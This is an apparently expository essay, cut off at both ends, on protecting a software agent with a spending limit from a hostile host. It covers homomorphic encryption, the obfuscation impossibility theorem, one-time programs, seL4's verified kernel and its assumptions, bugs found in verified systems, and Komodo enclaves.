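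This scheme can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply two of them together. In 2009, Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which can do both any number of times, enough for any computation. Such a scheme can hide any program. The owner encrypts the program's text as data, and the host runs an interpreter on the encrypted text, learning only limits on the program's size and running time. Fully homomorphic encryption is still much slower than ordinary computing.

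But encryption doesn't make the host compute the right function. Even without knowing the weights, the airline can guess that leaving out a term will improve its score.

| What the airline computes | What the traveler decrypts |
|---|---|
| E(2)³⁴⁰ × E(50)⁶ | 980, the true score |
| E(2)³⁴⁰ | 680, without the travel time |
| E(50)⁶ | 300, without the price |

All three results are valid encryptions, and the traveler, who doesn't know the price or the hours, can't tell which formula produced the number.

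Fully homomorphic encryption has the same weakness. Suppose the payment agent's total for the day is 80, stored in encrypted form, and a request for 30 arrives. The host is supposed to evaluate a formula that gives an encrypted 1 if the new total is at most 100 and an encrypted 0 otherwise. The correct result is 0, but the host can apply one more operation that turns it into 1 or, if the scheme has a public key, encrypt a 1 itself. The owner then decrypts an approval, even though the host never learned the total. Homomorphic encryption is useful because anyone can transform the encrypted data, so the owner needs separate evidence that the host applied the right transformation, such as a proof of correct execution.

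Encryption also makes it hard for an agent to act. If its decision to book a flight comes out encrypted, the airline can't read it, and an agent that carried the decryption key would expose it to the host. Sander and Tschudin suggested a partial solution, a signing function that the host can't detach from the rest of the agent. The host could then get signatures only on messages that the agent's own function produces.

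### The obfuscation theorem

Obfuscation would extend this idea to every program. An obfuscated program takes ordinary inputs and gives ordinary outputs, but its text is so scrambled that reading it reveals nothing beyond what those inputs and outputs show. If someone could obfuscate the payment agent this way, its text would contain the signing key, but the host couldn't extract the key or separate it from the comparison with 100.

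Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 conference paper, proved that no general method can do this. They define an obfuscator O as a procedure that turns any program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially longer and slower. O(P) must also act as a virtual black box. Suppose an efficient adversary A reads the text of O(P) and answers some yes-or-no question about P. There must then be an efficient simulator S that does almost equally well without the text, when all it can do is run P on inputs of its choice:

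> | Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1] | ≤ α(|P|)

Here S^P means S with the ability to run P, |P| is the length of P, and α is a function that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial.

To prove that this is impossible, Barak and colleagues pick two random strings, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long, and build two programs from them:

- C takes a string *x*. It outputs *b* if *x* = *a*, and *k* zeros otherwise.
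- D takes the text of a program. It runs that program on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

Let Z be a program that always outputs *k* zeros. Someone who can only run C and D on chosen inputs can hardly tell C from Z. C's output differs from Z's only on the input *a*, and each guess at *a* has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being right. D helps only if that person gives it a program that outputs *b* on *a*, and such a program is about as hard to guess. With *k* = 128, even a trillion guesses would have practically no chance of succeeding.

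An adversary who has the texts can tell C from Z by giving the obfuscated program's text to O(D) as input. However thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled C, O(C) still outputs *b* on *a*, so O(D) outputs 1. Given O(Z) instead, O(D) outputs 0 unless *b* is all zeros. The adversary only has to run one program on the other, without understanding either. The texts therefore reveal something that access to the functions doesn't.

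The argument so far covers two programs obfuscated separately. To get a single program, Barak and colleagues combine them into F, which takes an extra bit and behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. The adversary splits O(F) back into two programs and runs one on the other as before. The proof needs another step for circuits because they accept only inputs of a fixed size, and the obfuscated C may be too large to give to D. Barak and colleagues solve this with a construction that assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist too, so the theorem rules out efficient obfuscators without any unproven assumption.

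The theorem therefore rules out a single method that turns every program into a virtual black box. Assuming one-way functions exist, it still holds if the obfuscator may take unlimited time, or if the obfuscated program only has to agree with the original with high probability on each input. Barak and colleagues also construct signature schemes that are secure in the usual sense, but anyone given a program that signs with the secret key can compute the key. So the payment agent's author can't obfuscate arbitrary signing code and rely on a general theorem to guarantee that the key is safe.

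But the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating some programs. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and point to work on obfuscating programs that accept exactly one input, such as password checks. It might also be possible to obfuscate a particular signing program, but that would need its own proof.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that no efficient adversary can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and compute the same function. Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and Jain, Lin and Sahai announced one in 2020 that rests on better-studied assumptions.

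These constructions don't contradict the theorem. C and Z give different outputs on the input *a*, so indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't require their obfuscated versions to be hard to tell apart. Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that is far too slow to be practical but meets the weaker definition. It replaces each program with the alphabetically first program of the same length that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of the same length become identical, so nobody can tell which one was the original. But the replacement for C still outputs *b* on *a*, and running D on it reveals this.

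Indistinguishability obfuscation also doesn't guarantee that the payment agent's key stays secret. Barak and colleagues showed that it hides the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator could, if both are first padded to a suitable length. But if every program that signs with a particular key reveals that key, no obfuscator can keep the key secret.

In *Towards a Formal Model for Software Tamper Resistance*, Basile, Di Carlo and colleagues accept that a host can always alter or replace a program, and they count a change as tampering only if it defeats the defender's purposes. In their example, a home-banking program has to debit one account, credit another and log the transaction. The attack succeeds if the host obtains some of these effects without the rest, such as the credit without the debit. If the host obtains none of them, it has not used the program, which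 they regard as every user's right. Their definition doesn't require the program to be unintelligible, so the impossibility theorem for obfuscation doesn't apply to it. But someone still has to show that a particular protection method satisfies the definition.

### Copies, reruns and one-time programs

Even if the payment agent were perfectly obfuscated, the host could still get around the daily limit by rerunning a saved copy. Each run starts from the same state, so nothing in it can depend on earlier runs.

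Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum pointed out in *One-Time Programs* (2008) that any software can be copied and run again. The owner could prevent this by taking part in every run, but then the agent couldn't work while the owner was offline. They instead proposed one-time programs, which combine ordinary software with a small amount of hardware in the form of very simple memory devices. A user can run a one-time program on one input of their choice, and learns nothing about the program beyond the output.

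Each device, called a one-time memory, holds two keys and a bit that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs that key. It answers every later request with an error. The device's security assumes that nobody can tamper with the bit and that memory the device never reads never leaks. A key can safely leak once the device reads it, because the user is about to receive it anyway.

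The software part builds on a technique of Andrew Yao's, the garbled circuit. The owner writes the program as a circuit of logic gates and gives every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then replaces each gate with a table of encrypted entries. For a gate that outputs 1 only if its inputs *u* and *v* are both 1, the entries for the output *w* are:

| Keys that open the entry | Key inside |
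|---|---|
| *u*₀ and *v*₀ | *w*₀ |
| *u*₀ and *v*₁ | *w*₀ |
| *u*₁ and *v*₀ | *w*₀ |
| *u*₁ and *v*₁ | *w*₁ |

The owner shuffles the entries so that their order reveals nothing. A host that has *u*₁ and *v*₀ can open exactly one entry, which contains *w*₀. This looks like any other random key. The host uses it at the next gate and continues in the same way until it reaches the output.

In the basic version, the host gets the keys for the circuit's input from the one-time memories, one device for each input bit. Once it asks for *u*₁, it can never get *u*₀, so it can't run the program again on an input that needs *u*₀. It can copy the encrypted tables, but the copies are useless without the keys. Yao's technique by itself protects only against users who follow the protocol, so Goldwasser and colleagues use the devices to handle dishonest users as well.

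To limit the payment agent to 100 units, its owner could send the host ten one-time programs, each of which signs a single order for at most 10 units. Even if the host restored old data or set back the clock, it could get no more than ten orders signed. The agent wouldn't need to save a total of its spending, but the owner would have to send new devices to renew the allowance.

A tamper-resistant processor with a counter could also limit how many times a program runs. Goldwasser and colleagues preferred one-time memories because simple devices are cheaper and easier to examine, and because a processor that keeps using a secret key has more chances to leak it. *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) also studied sets of simple devices that let a receiver run a secret program once or a fixed number of times.

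In a 2022 blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had built the devices. He and his colleagues tried to imitate them with hardware that phones and cloud services already use to protect stored keys. This hardware, which Apple calls a counter lockbox, releases its key when given the right passcode and erases the key after too many wrong guesses.

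To imitate a one-time memory, the owner uses two lockboxes that each allow only one guess. The owner locks the first key in one with the passcode 0 and the second key in the other with the passcode 1, then shuffles them. An honest user who wants the first key tries 0 on both lockboxes. One outputs the first key, and the other erases the second. A cheating user tries 0 on one lockbox and, if that works, tries 1 on the other. This yields both keys half the time, so Green suggests using many more lockboxes for each bit to make cheating less likely to succeed.

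## seL4: a verified kernel and the machine it assumes

The redirection attack on self-hashing programs worked because the host had changed the operating system. An agent's owner might therefore prefer an operating system whose behaviour has been formally verified. The best-known candidate is seL4, a microkernel whose developers in Australia completed its main proof on 29 July 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, and a microkernel leaves out whatever can run as an ordinary program, including file systems, networking and device drivers.

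Leaving so much out of the kernel made the proof feasible. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system, and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

A program on seL4 can use a page of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a kernel record that identifies the object and its permitted uses. The payment agent's designer could give the agent the only capability for the memory that holds the running total. A complete Linux system could run alongside the agent in a virtual machine and handle the network. An attacker who took over Linux could drop or delay the agent's messages but couldn't change the total.

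### From the specification to the machine code

The central proof connects three versions of the kernel, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe in detail. The abstract specification states the effect of every call to the kernel without saying how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and comes from an automatic translation of a prototype in the language Haskell. The last version is about 8,700 lines of C, which programmers wrote by hand to make it fast. With the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, the team showed that each version does only what the version above it allows:

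> behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the executable specification ⊆ behaviours of the abstract specification

A property that holds for every behaviour of the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code. Most of the work went into invariants, which are conditions that every kernel operation has to preserve. About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned invariants. For example, a kernel might keep its queues of waiting programs as linked lists in which each entry points to its neighbours. The proof has to show that the links are right and that no pointer operation elsewhere in the kernel can damage them.

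The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. Researchers later added tools that prove the compiled kernel's machine code behaves as the C proof assumes. These tools would catch a back door of the kind Thompson described if a compiler inserted one into the kernel, because the machine code would do something that the C code doesn't.

A kernel can match its specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification as well, and these carry down to the code. In words, the integrity theorem is roughly this:

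If the capabilities give a program no authority to change some data, nothing the program does, including any sequence of kernel calls, will change that data.

This also stops a program from taking memory that belongs to another. As RISC-V International explains, the theorem limits which memory a program can read, but that isn't enough for confidentiality because secrets can leak without anyone reading them directly. A separate theorem covers confidentiality, but only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate domains.

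The first proof of the C code took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof script. By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, but their coverage still depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later or fuller accounts, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and the 2026 announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

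| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Each row describes one configuration running on a single processor core. Nobody has yet proved the integrity theorem for 64-bit x86 processors, which many cloud servers use. The x86 proof also leaves out the processor's support for virtual machines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a defect in this area that had let some programs crash the kernel in versions 4.0.0 through 13.0.0.

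### Seven assumptions, and a host that can break them

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions, about boot code, assembly code, hardware management, virtual memory, direct memory access, the hardware itself and side channels. The Foundation regards the list as an advantage because anyone who wants to trust the system can check a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This is true for an owner who controls the machine, but anyone else who controls it can also use the list to choose what to attack.

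**Boot code** is probably the easiest target. The proof begins once the kernel has loaded correctly and reached a consistent initial state, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. An administrator who can write to the boot disk can install a kernel with one permission check missing and restart the machine. The project once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but the host would run different code instead. This is the P and P′ problem again, with the kernel in place of the agent.

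The host can also run the genuine kernel and change which programs get which capabilities. At startup, seL4 hands all the free memory to the first ordinary program, which distributes it. In some configurations, a verified program does this according to a written description of the system. If the host supplies that description, it can give one of its own programs permission to write to the agent's memory. That program can then change the running total without violating the integrity theorem, because it has the authority to do so.

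**Assembly code** makes up about 340 lines of the kernel on Arm and mainly handles entering and leaving the kernel. A host that can replace the kernel could alter the assembly that runs on exit so that a program of its choice keeps the kernel's privileges. That program could then change any memory without using the C code that the proof covers.

**Hardware management** means keeping the processor's caches consistent with memory and its address translations up to date. When the kernel withdraws a program's access to a page, the processor may still hold the old translation, and the program can keep using the page until the kernel clears that translation. The proof assumes the kernel does this correctly. A host could remove the clearing instruction and leave the agent's memory open to a program that should have lost access. The assumption can also fail by accident. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4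 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a possible crash on 32-bit Arm, the family with the most complete proofs. The kernel had not checked whether a page was still in use before running cache operations on it.

**Virtual memory** is only partly an assumption, because the team proved a good deal about it. The proofs cover the kernel's use of virtual memory to separate programs. The kernel's own memory accesses also go through virtual memory, so the team worked out which conditions would make those accesses behave normally and proved that the kernel meets them. The proof assistant can't check that the list of conditions is complete, so readers have to trust the team on that. Instead of looking for a missing condition, a host can simply run seL4 as a guest on its own hypervisor. The addresses that seL4 treats as physical then go through a second translation, which the host controls, and the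 host can edit any page without seL4 executing an instruction.

**Direct memory access** lets a device such as a disk controller read and write memory without involving the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or well behaved. In December 2015 a user of the seL4 mailing list asked how the kernel enforces this. Another user pointed out that a program with access to a disk controller could apparently make it write the disk's contents to any memory address. Gerwin Klein, the first author of the 2009 paper, replied that seL4 doesn't enforce the assumption, and that whoever builds a system has to check it for that system.

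An IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, largely solves the problem in practice. But no verified configuration accounts for it. The host also decides whether the machine has an IOMMU and which devices are plugged in, and may be able to load new firmware onto a network card.

**The hardware** must work as the formal model predicts, within its normal operating conditions and without tampering. Heiser says "all bets are off" if someone overclocks or irradiates the processor, or uses row-hammer to flip bits in memory. A host with physical access can do all of these and can also attack the memory chips directly.

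**Side channels**, which leak information unintentionally through effects such as the time an operation takes, affect only the confidentiality theorem. The Foundation knows that its hardware model omits some of them. The theorem covers leaks through data stored in the kernel but not through timing. A host could run a program on the same processor as the payment agent, time that program's memory accesses, and work out which parts of the cache the agent had used. This could reveal something about the signing key. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, reports on continuing work to close this gap.

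The proofs also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked them correctly. The Foundation considers these two assumptions much less likely to cause problems than the other seven. They are also the only ones the host can't affect, because other people already checked the proofs on their own machines.

### Attacks that nobody had to foresee

Most attackers don't control the machine. They try to exploit a mistake in a program by sending it unexpected input over a network, and a proof can be a very strong defense against them. Defenders normally have to anticipate every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has invented yet. People who work on formal methods have long argued that a proof removes much of this burden.

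The theorem about the payment agent implies that no malformed request can make the agent run code of the sender's choice. If one could, the sender could make the agent sign an order for 101 units, but the theorem covers every possible request, and none leads to more than 100 units in a day. The specification doesn't mention malformed requests or injected code, and its writers needn't have thought about either. Almost any specification would rule out such an attack, even one that only forbade orders for negative amounts, since an attacker with full control could sign one of those too.

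The argument depends on the attacker gaining that much freedom. The agent's specification doesn't restrict who gets paid, so the proof could hold despite a smaller flaw that let an attacker redirect payments while keeping the total under 100. It could also hold even if the signing key leaked through timing.

The argument also requires the theorem to cover the route the attack takes. A host that writes new code into the agent's memory breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, so the argument doesn't apply. A verifier could drop some of the assumptions and try to prove that the limit of 100 holds whatever the disk returns. If that proof succeeded, the argument would also rule out attacks through the disk. The proof would fail for the payment agent, because an agent that accepts any total it reads can't keep to a daily limit.

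seL4's record fits this picture. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period the project found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware. This is the Foundation's own account, and if the proofs are right the verified code could hardly have done otherwise. But the contrast is informative because much of the unverified code belongs to the same small kernel and has also been in use for years.

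More recent evidence supports this. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced release 17.0.0, which followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in that release. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. A single event doesn't prove much, but DARPA did at least invite the kind of attacker that the theorems are about.

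### Where three verified systems went wrong

A verified program can still suffer an injection attack if its input first passes through unverified code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found an example in Verdi, a system in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Verdi's servers used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but the code that packed up a client's request didn't mark line breaks in the client's text. A client could therefore put a second command inside the first, and the server would execute both. The proof covered the protocol the servers use to agree, and that protocol worked as specified on the commands it received.

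Fonseca and colleagues studied Verdi and two other verified systems, IronFleet and Chapar, and spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in particular. They read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions, and tried to violate those assumptions. They also built a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

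| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang. One of the other two is more relevant to agents. When a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it tried to open the file with its saved state. If the operating system returned an error, perhaps because too many files were open, the server treated the file as missing and continued as if its earlier operations had never happened. A payment agent with this bug would restart with its spending total at zero. This would be rare on an honest machine, but a dishonest host can return the error whenever the agent approaches its spending limit.

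The bugs in the tools were more embarrassing. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it did not detect that the prover had crashed. It then reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted that false was true. Another bug had the same effect when a user interrupted the verifier. Both bugs were in the code around the prover, not in the prover itself.

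One of the specification bugs was arguably not a bug. IronFleet's servers executed repeated requests only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it part of the property they had set out to prove. But a user who had read only that IronFleet was verified might well have expected each request to be executed only once. If the requests were payment orders, executing one twice could be a serious error.

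Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. They also focused on source code and may have missed problems elsewhere. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of 555 concerned the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, they found no protocol bugs in the verified prototypes after months of searching, which suggests that the proofs worked and that the failures came from the proofs' assumptions.

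Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Such testing is a good way to check whether an ordinary operating system meets a program's assumptions. It's much less useful against a host, which can behave correctly during the tests and return errors later.

### Writing down the environment

Language models have recently made proofs much easier to produce, and Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. Their main example is OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. It starts from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers already use to feed random data to a library and see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify compiles the library and its harness into one program and automatically generates the theorem that this program does not crash on any input smaller than 64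 megabytes. An AI agent then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and an independent checker verifies it. The project applied this method to 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

But a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the theorem covers only that sequence. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should return no more data than remains, but it mistakenly compares the request with the size of the whole stream. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. This never triggers the bug, so the proof succeeds. A client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream starts its second read at position 40 and finishes at 80, 16 bytes past the end.

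Lim and colleagues propose replacing these with "verification harnesses". A harness treats its input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, in any order and any number, and skips those that would break the library's rules. A theorem about the harness then covers every client that follows the rules. AI agents extract the rules from the library's code and documentation. They write the rules about order in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, a client may not read before the first opening, or between a closing and the next opening. Other rules concern values, such as a requirement that a read not ask for more data than the client's buffer can hold.

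The group built verification harnesses for 29 of the libraries that OSS-Verify had handled, with 234 temporal rules in total. On average the new harnesses call 89.3 per cent of a library's functions, compared with 22.1 per cent for the old ones. The figure doesn't measure sequences of calls, so a harness could score 100 per cent and still use each function in only one way. The researchers checked the harnesses by hand and say that testing the libraries with them revealed new bugs.

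Nobody has yet proved the theorems that go with the new harnesses. They are harder because a prover can no longer follow one fixed path through the program and must instead find an invariant that holds after any legal sequence of calls. In the small example, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, which the faulty comparison fails to guarantee. For real libraries, the invariants involve memory that several calls share, and the proofs have to work at the level of machine code.

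A verification harness for a library can reasonably leave out clients that break the rules, because a crash would then be the client's fault. But a host has no reason to follow an agent's rules. A harness for the payment agent would have to include old files, false clocks and calls in the wrong order, and the agent would have to stay within its limit through all of them. OSS-Verify's theorems go some way towards this, since they hold for every response from the operating system that its model allows. They rule out crashes and memory errors, and cover any further check that the harness makes, such as whether decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. But unless the harness checked the daily total, an agent could sign an order for 5,000 units and still satisfy the theorem.

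## Komodo: verified isolation from the operating system, with remote attestation

seL4 can protect an agent only if the machine really runs seL4, and a host with administrator rights can install something else. With an enclave, the processor itself keeps other software out of the agent's memory, so the agent's owner no longer has to trust the host's operating system.

*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) describes how enclaves work in Intel's SGX, their first commercial version. The operating system still decides which memory an enclave gets and when it runs, but it can manage that memory only through special instructions, which check each request against a table of protected pages. The processor also encrypts these pages before they leave the chip. The operating system can therefore refuse to run an enclave, but it can't directly read or change the enclave's memory.

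### Tampering as a mismatch between two machines

XOM (execute-only memory), an earlier research design from Stanford, gives each program its own encryption key. While a program's data is on the chip, the processor tags it with the program's identity and checks the tag whenever a program uses the data. When the data moves to memory, the processor encrypts it and adds a hash of the data and its address. The operating system still has to manage the machine, so it can interrupt the program and move its encrypted data.

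In 2003, Lie, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, examined XOM with a model checker, a tool that explores the states a model can reach. They needed a precise definition of tampering, and they got one by running two models side by side. The ideal model has only registers, memory and one user program. The actual model adds a cache, tags, encryption and a hostile operating system that can copy, overwrite, discard or restore data in any order. Each step of the user program happens in both models, but the operating system's steps happen only in the actual one. Tampering has occurred if the checker reaches a state that breaks this condition:

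> For every register *r* tagged as the program's own, actual(*r*) = ideal(*r*).

Comparing registers is enough because XOM programs do all their calculations in registers. The definition is useful because nobody has to list the possible attacks in advance. The definition also permits the host to destroy data, because the processor halts the program when it tries to use that data, and a halted program hasn't computed anything wrong.

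The checker found a replay attack. XOM's designers had suggested protecting memory with a hash stored on the chip, but hadn't said exactly when to update it. To save time, Lie and colleagues first tried updating it only when data moved from the cache to memory. The table shows the attack with the payment agent's running total.

| Step | Cache | Memory | Total that the hash matches |
|---|---|---|---|
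| The agent saves a total of 60 | 60 | – | – |
| The processor moves it to memory | – | 60 | 60 |
| The agent saves 100 and signs an order for 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| The operating system discards the cached value | – | 60 | 60 |

The agent now reads 60, and the hash confirms it. It will sign another 40 units, for a total of 140 that day.

Their second attempt updated the hash more cheaply, by subtracting the old value's hash and adding the new one's. The checker defeated this too. Suppose the agent's total was 80 on Monday, went back to 0 on Tuesday morning, and is about to become 80 again. After the agent has read the 0, the operating system puts Monday's 80 back in memory. The processor doesn't check the old value before subtracting it, so it computes:

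> h(0) − h(80) + h(80) = h(0)

The hash still matches 0. The operating system can put a 0 in memory, and the agent will have its full allowance again.

The version that passed updates the hash on every write. It checks memory before each update and whenever data comes back from memory. This can be slow because each check reads the whole protected region, though the researchers expected that hash trees and caching could make the checks faster.

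Passing meant the checker found no further attack in a model with three each of registers, cache locations, memory locations and data values. Each run took four to six hours. Slightly larger models revealed nothing new, but the researchers acknowledge that this isn't a proof for a real machine. They also assumed encryption was unbreakable and ignored what a host could learn by watching which addresses a program uses.

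Lie and colleagues also worked out what an operating system must do for a program to make progress. It must return any data it has moved before the program resumes, and it must not overwrite the program's data. A hostile host can break these rules, so they don't guarantee that the payment agent will run.

### Komodo's monitor and its page database

SGX's security depends on complex instructions inside the processor. Intel had verified abstract models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo and colleagues saw no formal connection between those models and the actual chips. Hardware is also slow to change. Intel specified a second version of SGX in October 2014 but three years later hadn't announced a processor that supported it.

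Komodo moves most of this work into a small program called the monitor, which the researchers wrote in assembly language and verified. The hardware has to provide only protected memory, protected modes for running the monitor and the enclaves, a secret key for attestation, and random numbers. The prototype uses TrustZone, an Arm technology that divides a processor into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and a secure world for protected software.

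The monitor keeps a page database, which records whether each protected page is free and, if not, which enclave owns it and what it contains. A page in use has one of six types, such as data, page table or thread. The operating system must choose which page to allocate, and the monitor rejects the request if the database lists that page as in use. This keeps the monitor simple, because it only has to check the operating system's choices.

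An operating system that wanted to run the payment agent would make these calls:

| Call | Effect |
|---|---|
| InitAddrspace | Creates an empty enclave from two free pages |
| InitL2PTable | Adds a table that maps the agent's addresses to pages |
| MapSecure | Copies a page of the agent's code or data into protected memory |
| MapInsecure | Adds a page shared with the operating system, for requests and signed orders |
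| InitThread | Sets the address where the agent starts |
| Finalise | Ends construction, fixes the measurement and allows the agent to run |
| Enter, Resume | Starts the agent, or continues it after an interrupt |
| Stop, Remove | Ends the agent for good and frees its pages |

The operating system controls how the enclave is built and can load altered code, but the measurement will reflect any change. If an interrupt arrives while the agent is running, the monitor saves the agent's registers in a protected page before returning control to the operating system. If the agent crashes, the operating system receives only the type of error.

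Even this small design was hard to get right without a proof. The group first wrote an unverified version with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. Its InitAddrspace checked that both pages were free, but not that they were two different pages. The researchers noticed this bug only when they couldn't prove that the call kept the database consistent. They also found that the old version could treat some of the monitor's own memory as ordinary memory, which would have let the operating system pass those pages to an enclave.

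### The noninterference theorem

Komodo's main security theorem compares two runs that look the same to some observer. Let *s* be the state of the machine and *d* the page database, and write ≈ for "looks the same to the observer". Apart from a few exceptions, the theorem is:

> If (*s*₁, *d*₁) ≈ (*s*₂, *d*₂), and the same monitor call turns these states into (*s*₁′, *d*₁′) and (*s*₂′, *d*₂′), then (*s*₁′, *d*₁′) ≈ (*s*₂′, *d*₂′).

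Since the result holds for each call, it also holds for any sequence of calls.

For confidentiality, the observer is a hostile operating system working with a hostile enclave. Suppose two machines differ only in the payment agent's signing key. They look the same to the observer before the call, so they must look the same afterwards, which means the call can't have revealed anything about the key.

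For integrity, the observer is the agent's own enclave. Suppose the agent's pages are the same on both machines, but another enclave's data differs between them. After any call, the agent's pages must still be the same on both, so the other enclave's data can't have affected the running total.

The exceptions cover information that an enclave has to release. The operating system learns why the enclave stopped, the value it returned, and which spare pages it took or gave back. Ferraiuolo and colleagues allow these disclosures through four axioms, each applying only at particular moments.

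The proof doesn't depend on the code inside an enclave. It assumes the enclave may overwrite any register or page it can access, so the theorem protects any program, including a badly written one. But an enclave can still write its own secrets to a shared page or act on bad data it reads from one.

Komodo establishes one of the four conditions behind the payment agent's proof, that nothing else writes to the agent's memory. It assumes that the processor adds correctly, and it does not address the disk or the clock. The host can therefore still return false answers when the agent requests a file or the time from the operating system.

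### What the proof trusts and what it cost

Ferraiuolo and colleagues trust the processor, the bootloader that starts the monitor, the assembler, the linker, the program verifier Dafny, and Z3, the automated prover that Dafny uses. They also trust their specification of the monitor and their model of the Arm processor, which covers 25 instructions. Finally, they trust a small program that prints the verified code as assembly text.

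When the researchers ran the verified monitor, they found several bugs, all in trusted or loosely specified parts. The printing program used the wrong registers in some instructions. Some accesses to control registers lacked the instructions that make changes take effect in the right order. The bootloader, the monitor and the Linux driver used inconsistent cache settings, so the contents of a shared page could appear different in the two worlds.

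Trusting Z3 is reasonable but not entirely safe. Dafny accepts a program when Z3 reports that no counterexample exists, and nobody can check that answer by looking at it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports cases in which Z3 and other provers gave this answer wrongly. These cases don't show that Komodo's proof is wrong, but they are a good reason to have provers produce certificates that a smaller, verified program can check, as Philipp does.

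Komodo took about two person-years of work, not counting a hashing routine borrowed from earlier work. Six months of this went into adding dynamic memory, the main feature of Intel's second version of SGX. The monitor has 2,710 lines of implementation, 4,446 of trusted specification and 18,655 of proof. Checking everything takes four hours on one processor core. Entering and leaving an enclave takes 738 processor cycles. Other researchers measured about 7,100 for SGX, but on a different kind of processor and with memory encryption.

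The Komodo paper says its prototype offers no practical security. The prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi 2, which can't isolate the protected memory from the operating system and has no hardware key for attestation. The proof also requires the monitor and its enclaves to share a single core, and it doesn't cover side channels such as cache timing.

Later projects dealt with the single-core limit. *Sanctorum*, by Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, presents a monitor for multiprocessors that implements a formally verified specification. In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm verified an early version of the firmware for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which protects whole virtual machines. Their proof covered C and assembly code running on several cores at once. VeriSMo, from 2024, is a verified security module written in Rust that runs inside virtual machines on AMD processors.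 Like the Arm project, it still trusts the processor, but its proof must allow for a host that can interrupt the module and change the hardware's state at any time.

### From a measurement to a decision

Isolation alone doesn't help a distant bank, which can't see whether the host used an enclave at all. Remote attestation gives it evidence. Komodo's authors left the remote part for later, but Lampson (2020), in *Lecture 21 Notes*, explains how the chain would work. With the payment agent, it goes roughly like this:

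1. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the monitor and signs a statement that a certain key belongs to a monitor with that hash.
2. While the operating system builds the agent's enclave, the monitor hashes the contents, address and permissions of each protected page, along with the starting address. Finalise turns the result into the agent's measurement.
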